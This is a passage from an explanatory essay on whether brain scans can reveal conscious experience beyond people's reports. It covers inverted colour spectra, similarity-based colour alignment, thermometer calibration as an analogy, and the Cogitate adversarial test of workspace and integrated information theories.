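Training the decoder on reports would help in most experiments on perception, as it does in binocular rivalry. In 2015, a photograph of a striped dress spread online, and some people saw the dress as blue and black while others saw it as white and gold. A decoder trained on what viewers said might well tell the two groups apart. But Ann and Ben both say "red" when the rings are red, so their report labels are identical to the stimulus labels on every trial.

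### When matching patterns would count against an exchange

The table is based on the assumption that the same pattern can accompany one experience in Ann and a different one in Ben. Someone who rejects that assumption can draw a stronger conclusion from the study. If the same brain activity always produces the same colour experience, then Ben's colour experience cannot be inverted relative to Ann's unless his brain responds differently from hers.

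The decoder could then detect the swap. Suppose, using invented figures, that when an ordinary person looks at red rings, it outputs "red" 60 percent of the time and "green" and "yellow" 20 percent of the time each. Suppose also that colour experience depends on activity in the area it reads. If Ben's experiences of red and green are swapped, his brain must respond to red rings as other people's brains respond to green ones. The decoder would output "green" on 60 percent of his red trials and "red" on only 20 percent.

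Now suppose that in ten trials with red rings, the decoder outputs "red" six times, "green" twice and "yellow" twice. The Bayes factor in favour of ordinary vision over exchanged vision is

(0.6 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.2 / 0.6)² × (0.2 / 0.2)² = 3⁴ = 81

That counts as strong evidence by the convention Poldrack quotes. But if experience can vary freely while brain activity stays the same, these ten outputs are just as likely whether or not Ben is inverted. The Bayes factor is then 1, and more trials wouldn't change it. The evidence therefore depends entirely on the assumption that brain activity constrains experience, which the experiment doesn't test.

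The assumption is reasonable. Within one person, activity in visual cortex follows reported changes in experience fairly closely, and few scientists expect that two brains in exactly the same state would have different experiences. But the brains would have to match in whatever determines the experience, and Bannert and Bartels compared voxel responses, which are much coarser. If neurons that prefer red and neurons that prefer green swapped roles within a voxel, its average response might hardly change.

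The patterns that carried over from brain to brain also depended, at least in part, on location. Knowing that cortex representing the area near the centre of the visual field responds more to yellow shows where yellow has the most effect, but little about what makes yellow look yellow. Scanning a man with exchanged cone pigments would help show where the colour maps come from. If they arise from the way the brain is wired to the two kinds of cone, red rings would produce the map that green rings produce in other people, and the decoder would classify them as green. If the maps arise from something that affects the light before it reaches the cones, such as the yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina, his maps would look normal and the decoder would miss the exchange.

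Bannert doubts that such an experiment would settle the question. He told Dolan that the mapping between neural processes and experience "may still differ wildly across people", and he would bet against anyone finding a clear neural correlate of consciousness in the next 25 years.

### Comparing similarities instead of colours

Another approach compares the relations between colours rather than single colours. Ann cannot describe her red to Ben, but she can tell him that orange looks more like red than blue does. If his red were her green, some of his judgments about which colours look alike might differ from hers.

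Researchers usually compare two people's colour experiences using representational similarity, with ratings in place of brain responses. They correlate Ann's ratings of how similar each pair of colours looks with Ben's. This assumes that Ann's red corresponds to Ben's red, which is the point in dispute.

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of colour similarity ratings without assuming that red in one corresponds to red in the other. They hid the names of the colours and searched for the matching that made the two sets agree best. They used the names only afterwards, to check whether red had been matched with red.

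In a simple example with four colours, Ann and Ben each rate how different every pair looks, from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). Ben's colours have numbers instead of names, and each person's pairs are listed from most to least alike.

| Ann's pair | Rating | Ben's pair | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 2 | Patches 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Orange, yellow | 3 | Patches 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Red, yellow | 4 | Patches 3 and 4 | 5 |
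| Red, blue | 5 | Patches 1 and 4 | 5 |
| Yellow, blue | 6 | Patches 1 and 3 | 6 |
| Orange, blue | 7 | Patches 1 and 2 | 6 |

Ann's two closest pairs both include orange, and Ben's both include patch 2, so patch 2 is probably his orange. Ann's closest pair joins orange with red, and Ben's joins patch 2 with patch 4, so patch 4 is his red. That makes patch 3 yellow and patch 1 blue. The ratings then differ by 1 for two pairs and agree for the other four, so the squared differences add up to 2. Of the 24 possible matchings, the next best exchanges red and yellow and has a total of 6.

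With 93 colours, the number Kawakita and colleagues used, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible matchings, and no computer can try them all. Their algorithm looks for the matching that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j for the first group, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l for the second, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the algorithm matches i with k. The sum runs over all combinations. The algorithm starts from many guesses and keeps the best result.

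The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. The team's earlier paper on the same ratings found that groups of people with typical vision could be matched correctly with one another. When the team matched the typical group with the colour-blind group, only 7 of the 93 colours (7.53 percent) were matched to themselves, compared with one in 93 by chance. Yet the ordinary correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.57, which taken alone would look like decent agreement.

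So the method can detect a real difference between people, but colour blindness is an easy test. Red and green look more alike to colour-blind people than to others, even allowing for compensation in some of their brains, and this directly changes the pattern of ratings. An inverted spectrum would be harder to detect because it changes the pattern as little as possible.

Kawakita and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group because one person would need about six hours to rate all 4,278 pairs of the 93 colours, at five seconds a pair. If one of the 426 typical volunteers had exchanged colours, the average would hardly change. The matching shows that typical colour vision has a stable structure across groups, but Locke asked about two particular men.

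Kawakita and colleagues also matched the typical group with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, which they asked to rate the same colours from the codes that computers use for them. GPT-4 matched on 91.4 percent of the colours. A standard mathematical colour space matched on only 4.3 percent, although its correlation with people's ratings (0.71) was nearly as high as GPT-4's (0.77). GPT-4 had presumably learned the structure from text about colour. Hardly anyone would conclude that red looks to GPT-4 as it looks to Ann, so a shared structure of similarities isn't enough for a shared experience.

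### Exchanges that leave every similarity unchanged

In *Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint* (1999), the psychologist Stephen Palmer worked out which exchanges of colours a comparison of similarities could miss. These are the symmetries of colour space, the rearrangements that keep every distance between colours the same.

If red, yellow, green and blue sat at the corners of a perfect square, Ann would rate neighbouring colours, such as red and yellow, as 4 apart, and opposite colours, such as red and green, as 6 apart. If Ben's red and green were swapped relative to Ann's, his ratings would still be identical to hers, because his yellow would still be 4 from both red and green, and those two would still be 6 apart. Of the 24 ways to match Ann's four colours to Ben's, eight would fit perfectly, and the algorithm would have no way to identify the true one.

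Real colour space is less regular. Suppose Ann rates red and yellow as 5 apart but green and yellow as only 3 apart. If Ben's red and green were exchanged relative to Ann's, a tomato and a banana would look to him the way grass and a banana look to her, so he would rate them 3 apart where she rates them 5. The algorithm would then match his red with her green, revealing the exchange.

Palmer used the known irregularities to rule out most exchanges. For example, the most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark. If yellow and blue changed places, Ben would see vivid yellow objects as dark, and his judgments of lightness would reveal the exchange. It could stay hidden only if black and white were swapped as well. An exchange of red and green doesn't require that second swap, because vivid reds and vivid greens are closer in lightness, which is why it remains the philosophers' favourite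 example.

Even red and green may not be symmetrical enough to be swapped without anyone noticing. English has a common word for light red, "pink", but none for light green. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and blue, and swapping red and green would swap those two ranges. The successful matching with 93 colours is also evidence of asymmetry, because if colour space had a true mirror symmetry, the algorithm would have settled on the mirror image about as often as on the right answer.

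The main question is where these irregularities come from. Ben could have picked up some of them from other people along with his vocabulary. If he learned that a wide range of hues counts as green and only a narrow range as yellow, this might affect his ratings whatever the hues look like to him. *Asymmetries in hue measured behaviorally and with visual evoked potentials* mentions evidence that macaque monkeys lack human-like colour categories, even though their eyes and early visual areas encode colour much as ours do. This suggests that colour categories have more to do with concepts and language than with vision.

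The same paper also describes contrary evidence from visual evoked potentials, the voltages measured on the scalp after a person sees a picture, which were unequal for different hues. These signals presumably reflect how strongly neurons respond rather than how people interpret the response, so at least some of the irregularity seems to arise in early visual cortex. An irregularity built into vision is much harder for an exchanged Ben to imitate than one he learned at school.

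The differences researchers find in how people see color are very unlike a simple swap of one color for another. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* cites work in which people judged how much red, yellow, green or blue they saw in a range of hues. Their judgments varied because of several independent factors, each affecting a narrow band of hues. One person might judge oranges to be redder than another person does, while the two judge greens alike.

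Palmer thought that behaviour could reveal only the structure of experience. Ben's experiences might all be of a kind that Ann has never had, as foreign to her as colour is to someone blind from birth, and still stand in the same relations to one another as hers do. His ratings would then match hers for every pair of colours. The irregularities of colour space rule out Ben having Ann's colours in the wrong places, but not his having experiences of a different kind.

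## Whether a scan can show more than a report

Suppose a volunteer says that a patch looks green, but a decoder that has nearly always matched earlier volunteers' reports outputs "red". The only reason to trust the decoder is its record of matching such reports, so it seems odd to trust it over the volunteer's report.

Jimenez and colleagues describe an ideal instrument, a "consciousness-meter", that would let anyone observe another person's experience, but they cannot yet conceive of a feasible way to build one. Methods that seem to do without reports still rely on them. In studies of binocular rivalry, for example, researchers can use reflexive eye movements instead of button presses only because they first checked that the two matched. Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2021), in *Finding the neural correlates of consciousness will not solve all our problems*, argue that any fault in the reports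 used to validate such a substitute carries over to it, and that if the reports were reliable enough to validate it, there was no reason to look for a substitute.

A measure that was first checked against people's reports can still improve on them. Using eye movements removes the need to plan a button press, which is useful even if they are no more accurate than reports. Thermometers became more trustworthy than the judgments people first used to check them.

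### From touch to thermometers

McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, retells the history of the thermometer, following the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang. People could once judge how hot something was only by touch. Experimenters noticed that the hotter a thing felt, the more it made a fluid in a tube expand. The best explanation was that temperature caused both the feeling and the expansion. They could then use the fluid to measure the temperature of things too hot to touch, such as boiling water.

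Scientists could also use the thermometer to correct the sense of touch. If someone moves one hand from cold water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and the mistake arises because the hands started at different temperatures. Chang calls this gradual improvement "epistemic iteration".

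Scans already do something like measuring boiling water. When an unresponsive patient imagines tennis on request, the scan supplies an answer where there was no report to contradict. Correcting a report is harder, because agreement between two measures does not show which is better. Suppose that people are right about whether they saw a faint face on 97 percent of trials, that a decoder is right on 98 percent, and that they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 95.1 percent of trials. If the people were right 98 percent of the time and the decoder 97 percent, they would also agree on 95.1 percent. In general,

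2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where a is the rate of agreement and p and q are the two accuracies. Swapping p and q changes nothing.

A third measure can help show whether the decoder or the reports are more accurate. Suppose the size of a person's pupils correctly indicates whether they saw the face on 90 percent of trials. It would agree with the decoder on 88.4 percent of trials and with the reports on 87.6 percent, which favours the decoder. The three rates of agreement between the measures are enough to work out the accuracy of each. Thermometer makers could make the same kind of comparison using tubes of mercury, alcohol and air.

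The calculation assumes that all three measures track the same thing and that their errors are unrelated. In the experiment with hidden gratings, a decoder could detect a grating's tilt from activity in V1 even when people's guesses were no better than chance. Any other measure that responded to the hidden grating would agree with the decoder. The calculation would then make the reports look inaccurate, even if people were right that they had seen nothing.

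### Where to start

Despite this difficulty, some researchers want to improve measures of consciousness the way scientists improved thermometers. They would start with cases nobody disputes and look for abilities that accompany reported awareness. McKilliam lists several, such as overriding a response primed by an earlier stimulus and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had these abilities and lost them under the same conditions as people do, that would be evidence that fish have experiences.

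Lacking these abilities could also count against a report. McKilliam suggests that if someone reported vivid images but lacked all the signs that people with aphantasia lack, such as pupils that respond to imagined brightness, the best explanation might be that the report was unreliable. This evidence doesn't involve a scan, but a reliable brain measure could be added to it.

McKilliam doubts that this will work as well as it did for temperature, because temperature was one thing and researchers who study consciousness may be dealing with several, including perceptual processing, the availability of information to the rest of the brain, and the monitoring of one's own mental states. These researchers also disagree about what to trust at the start. The philosopher Matthias Michel proposed two rough principles that could be used to correct each other. One is that people who can respond meaningfully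 to something are more likely to be conscious of it, and the other is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

These principles have conflicted since the earliest experiments. Jimenez and colleagues describe a nineteenth-century study in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves by comparing two slightly different pressures on a finger. Even when they rated their preference between the answers as zero, their forced guesses were well above chance. Someone who trusts reports will conclude that they detected the difference unconsciously, while someone who trusts performance will suspect that they felt it faintly and did not say so. Michel and Ian Phillips disagree in much the same way about blindsight, which Phillips takes to be degraded conscious vision.

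McKilliam borrows an analogy from Chang to explain why such disagreements may not fade. Newton's method finds the solutions of an equation by improving a guess again and again. For x² = 4, the rule is

new guess = (old guess + 4 / old guess) / 2

Starting from 0.1, the guesses run 20.05, 10.12, 5.26, 3.01, 2.17 and soon approach 2. Starting from −0.1, they approach −2. The equation has two solutions, so a small difference in the first guess can change the answer. Similarly, researchers who start by trusting reports might settle on self-monitoring or general availability as the mark of consciousness, while those who start by trusting performance might settle on perceptual processing.

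McKilliam has suggested that researchers agree more than they seem to about starting with reports, but calls this speculative. In easy cases, such as a healthy person looking at a large red square, the choice between reports and performance makes no difference because the two match. It matters for faint, masked and unattended pictures, where a researcher might also want to trust a scan over a person's report.

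### If a mental state is a brain state

Some philosophers would avoid the problem of calibration by claiming that an experience simply is a kind of brain activity. On that view, detecting the activity amounts to detecting the experience. Levin and Aharon considered this possibility in 2011, when they asked whether reverse inference could achieve anything that is impossible with behavioural tests alone. They accepted that it might achieve some things more easily. Their argument has three premises:

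1. If type identity theory is true, reverse inference can exceed the limits of behavioural tests.
2. If functionalism is true, it cannot.
3. Type identity theory is untenable, for reasons that strongly support functionalism.

Type identity theory holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever state is caused by injury and makes a person pull away, complain and want it to stop.

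The premise about identity theory is true in principle, but it does not tell researchers which kind of brain activity seeing red is. Suppose that whenever people report red, V4 is active and exchanges signals with the frontal lobe. If the experience is the V4 activity, a scan that finds this activity alone in someone who gives no report has found an experience of red, but if the experience is the exchange of signals, it has not. Reports cannot decide between the two, because both are present whenever people report red.

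The premise about functionalism depends on what counts as a role. Two calculators might give the same answer to every sum, one by looking it up in a stored table and the other by adding digit by digit. If a role consists only of inputs and outputs, the calculators have the same role, and opening them would reveal no relevant difference. But many functionalists include the internal steps, so opening the calculators could reveal a difference that their answers did not. On that view, Levin and Aharon's conclusion would hold only if the internal steps always affected behaviour in some way. They often do, which is why psychologists measure reaction times. The calculator that adds digit by digit should take longer over long numbers, unless it is designed to take the same time over every sum.

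The usual objection to type identity theory is that different physical systems seem able to have the same mental state. If an octopus can feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours, pain cannot be identical to a state of the human brain. Identity theorists answer that identities can be local, holding only within one kind of system. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum filled with radiation has a temperature without any molecules. Pain could likewise be one kind of activity in people and another in octopuses, and that could be enough for a researcher who scans only people.

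However, local identities between brain activity and experience may hold for only one person at a time, because human brains differ and one area can sometimes take over the work of another after an injury. Researchers would then have to find the identity for each person through that person's own reports. They could use a scan to learn about moments when the person says nothing, such as during sleep, but they could not apply the result to a stranger. So Levin and Aharon have not shown that scans are limited to what behaviour can show. Their opponents still have to identify which brain activity is the experience, and they have only reports to start from.

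### Experience that nobody reports

Block has long argued that people can experience more than they can report, and in 2007 he supported this with evidence from brief displays. In an experiment George Sperling published in 1960, people saw three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. When they tried to name all the letters, they managed about four. In other trials, a tone sounded just after the letters vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to name. They could then name about three of the row's four letters. Because they did not know in advance which row it would be, they must briefly have had about nine of the 12 letters available.

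People in such experiments also tend to say that they saw all the letters. Block believes them, and argues that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail but that the system that holds information for reporting has room for only about four. Victor Lamme's group found that a cue gave a similar advantage with rectangles, even when it came more than a second after the display disappeared.

Block also points out that visual cortex can represent many items at once, while the networks that make information available for report can handle only a few. Lamme and others had proposed that people see something when signals pass back and forth within visual cortex, a view known as recurrent processing theory. If this theory is right, the brain's machinery for seeing has a larger capacity than its machinery for reporting, as we would expect from Sperling's results.

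Others think people might experience only that there were rows of letters, plus the details of a few, while the other details stay unconscious until the cue selects them. The experiment would then show only that people take in more information than they can report, which nobody disputes. Phillips suggests instead that a cue arriving just after the display can affect how people experience the display itself. In that case, they never experienced the uncued letters in as much detail as the cued ones.

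Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett made a more general objection in 2011. They imagined an operation that disconnects a patient's colour area from the rest of the brain but leaves it working normally. The patient looks at a red apple and says it has no colour. If activity in the colour area were sufficient for experiencing colour, the patient would be experiencing red while sincerely denying it. Nothing the patient did could be evidence of that experience. Cohen and Dennett concluded that a theory which separates experience from all access lies outside science.

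The possibility of experience without access also creates a problem for researchers who want to rule out brain areas as neural correlates of consciousness (NCC). They usually do this by finding information in an area that never turns up in people's reports. For example, V1 can register stripes so fine that people see only a uniform field. Kozuch, in *The received method for ruling out brain areas from being NCC undermines itself*, argues that such cases prove nothing if experience without access is possible. Information that people cannot access would be missing from their reports whether or not they experienced it. The missing reports are equally likely either way, so their Bayes factor is 1. Kozuch considers the objection that this reasoning would also fail to rule out a conscious spinal cord.

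Most people will give up one of the premises rather than accept that a spinal cord is conscious. But Sperling's volunteers differ from Cohen and Dennett's patient, because they could have reported any row, while the patient can never report the colour. Experience that someone *could* have reported but didn't is much less mysterious, and experiments provide evidence about it, though they have not settled whether it occurs.

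A scan would give only limited help in deciding whether people see more than they report. A decoder might detect all 12 letters in visual cortex before the tone sounds, which would show that the brain had processed them. Block would argue that the same activity accompanies letters people do report seeing, so the simplest conclusion is that they saw the others too. Critics can answer that the reported letters came with both visual activity and access, so the data cannot show whether the activity alone would have been enough for seeing them.

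### What a location shows

Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup describe what imaging contributes as a correlation between two correlations. Researchers assume that the scan correlates with whatever neural process underlies the experience, and that reports correlate with the experience, but they find only a correlation between the scan and the reports.

The strength of this last correlation therefore says little by itself. If errors in the two measurements are unrelated,

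observed correlation = (scan with process) × (process with experience) × (report with experience)

Suppose the observed correlation between scans and reports is 0.56. This could happen if the brain process and the experience were perfectly correlated, the scan correlated with the process at 0.7, and reports correlated with the experience at 0.8. It could also happen if the process and the experience correlated at only 0.69, and the scan and reports each correlated at 0.9 with what they measure. Nobody can measure the three correlations separately.

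Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup also object to choosing between theories of consciousness by where in the brain its correlates lie. They point out that supporters of higher-order theories, for example, usually place the brain's representations of its own perceptions in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobe, because forming them resembles other abilities, such as judging one's own performance, that seem to depend on that area. This is a reverse inference about a theory. If the correlate of seeing turned out to lie at the back of the brain, a higher-order theorist could say that the higher-order representations were there.

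It is also hard to tell from a scan how many mental states a person is in. Suppose a signal arrives in V1 and spreads forward, and the person then reports seeing the picture. A higher-order theorist will describe one state in visual cortex and a second that represents it. Someone who thinks conscious states refer to themselves will describe a single state that develops over time. Both descriptions fit the same recording, because nothing in it marks where one state ends and the next begins.

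Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup want theorists to adapt their theories to the kind of data available and to make predictions about behaviour that differ from those of rival theories. The first suggestion is sensible, but the second would leave some of the main disputes unresolved, because theories of unreported experience disagree about cases in which people behave identically. The location of brain activity can also count against a theory if its supporters committed to a location before seeing the data.

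### Two theories, three predictions

Supporters of two theories made that kind of commitment for the Cogitate Consortium, a project whose planning began in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). Theorists from both sides and neutral researchers agreed on an experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, before the final report.

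Supporters of the global neuronal workspace theory give the prefrontal cortex a central part in broadcasting what a person sees. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts influence one another as a unified whole, a quantity called phi (Φ). Its supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the brain. Researchers cannot test either theory's mathematical core directly, so they tested claims about where and when brain activity should appear.

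| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can decode | The prefrontal cortex carries what the person sees | The back of the brain carries it, and adding prefrontal data does not help |
| Timing | A short burst in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture |
| Connections | Brief synchrony between prefrontal and object-responsive areas | Lasting synchrony between object-responsive areas and V1 or V2 |

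*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results from 256 participants: 120 had fMRI, 102 had MEG, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They saw easily visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented characters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, they looked for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and invented characters were irrelevant to the task.

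The team guarded against circular analysis by adjusting its methods on a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data and reporting results from the rest, which came from 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

Decoders could tell faces from objects using activity from either the back of the brain or the prefrontal cortex. With electrodes, accuracy was above 95 percent at the back and about 70 percent in the prefrontal cortex. With fMRI, it was about 75 and 60 percent, respectively. But decoders could detect which way a face was turned only at the back. Electrode accuracy there was about 95 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, while prefrontal electrodes gave no reliable result. MEG gave a weak prefrontal result of 35 percent, possibly because signals leaked in from further back. Adding prefrontal data never improved on decoding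 from the back alone.

The timing results were worse for workspace theory. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture lasted. That was enough to count as a pass for integrated information theory, but the number was small, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen.

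Neither theory passed the planned test of connections. The synchrony with V1 and V2 was brief and at lower frequencies than predicted. A different measure, which the team used only afterwards, did show brief links with the prefrontal cortex at the time workspace theory had predicted. The test was less able to detect the connections the other theory predicted, because only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

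### Whether the study measured experience

Every picture was visible and the decoders learned from stimulus labels, so their success shows that an area carries information about the picture, but not that the information is part of the experience. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply that they wanted to challenge the theories, not to find the neural correlate of consciousness. They add that when the pictures are clear, a failure is hard to blame on a weak signal.

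If people saw which way a face was turned and the prefrontal cortex carried no information about it, that area cannot be broadcasting everything people see. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people noticed pictures irrelevant to the task. The measurements may still have missed something. In fMRI, between 34 and 55 percent of prefrontal voxels showed positive evidence of carrying no information about orientation, 1 to 9 percent showed evidence of carrying it, and the rest were inconclusive. None of the recordings came from single neurons, so they could have missed a mixture of cells that prefer different orientations.

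The positive results support much weaker conclusions. Activity at 25 electrodes tracked how long the picture was shown, but it might have reflected either the experience or only the picture on the screen, as activity in the retina does. To tell which, experimenters would have to make the picture and the experience last for different lengths of time.

Workspace theorists made a similar argument in defence of their theory in their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They count several findings as confirmation, including the early prefrontal burst and its appearance for irrelevant pictures. They also argue that a study using only visible pictures could not test the theory's central claim, about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. That is fair, but they had agreed to the design and to the prediction of a second burst. People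 plainly noticed when a picture vanished, and the theorists now have to explain how they did so without a second burst.

Supporters of integrated information theory claimed success on decoding and timing, and suggested that the synchrony was missing because there were too few electrodes in V1 and V2. Each side treated its successes as informative and its main failure as a reason to investigate further. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* doubts that such projects can eliminate theories. There are more than two dozen theories, each project takes years and tests only a few of them, and theorists can revise a theory after a bad result.

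They can do so because the parts tested were claims about anatomy. Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup's warning applies here. The prefrontal failures count against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, but not against versions in which it only makes content elsewhere in the brain conscious. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* holds that the more important lesson is about measurement rather than the theories.

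### The charge of pseudoscience

A much angrier argument concerned whether integrated information theory deserved testing. After the consortium announced early results in 2023, a large group of researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made the case at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* The contributors include Owen, who led the tennis study, and Phillips, Tong and Lieberman.

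Klincewicz and colleagues argue that nobody could ever calculate phi for a human brain, since the calculation would have to cover every part of it at every scale of space and time. Researchers can calculate phi exactly only for tiny idealised systems. Integrated information theory also implies that some simple grids of logic gates are conscious, even when the gates are inactive. Such a grid does nothing that could reveal its experience, so no observation could confirm or refute the claim. Klincewicz and colleagues also say that the tests the theory has passed do not address its core claims or separate it sufficiently from its rivals.

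That complaint is reasonable for the location and timing results, since recurrent processing theory would predict much the same. The prediction about lasting synchrony was more distinctive, and it failed, so at least some of what the theory's supporters say can be refuted. But they could drop that prediction and keep the mathematics, and the charge against the theory's core would still apply.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, replied that the attack exposes a crisis in computational functionalism, which they describe as the field's dominant view. This repeats Levin and Aharon's dispute. A conscious but inactive grid is absurd if experience depends on what a system does, but merely surprising if it depends on how the system is physically built, in which case behaviour is the wrong place to look for evidence. Brain scans from people who can see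 and report a picture are compatible with both views.

The frontal lobe's role also remains unsettled. Stockart and colleagues, who reviewed 37 intracranial studies, wrote in July 2026 that three decades of work had produced no consensus on whether the neural correlates of consciousness include prefrontal areas. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan a follow-up that will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can choose where to put the electrodes in these animals, so the study may fill some gaps in the recordings. The animals cannot describe what they see, so the researchers will have to infer their experience from behaviour, or assume that an animal looking at a clear picture sees it.
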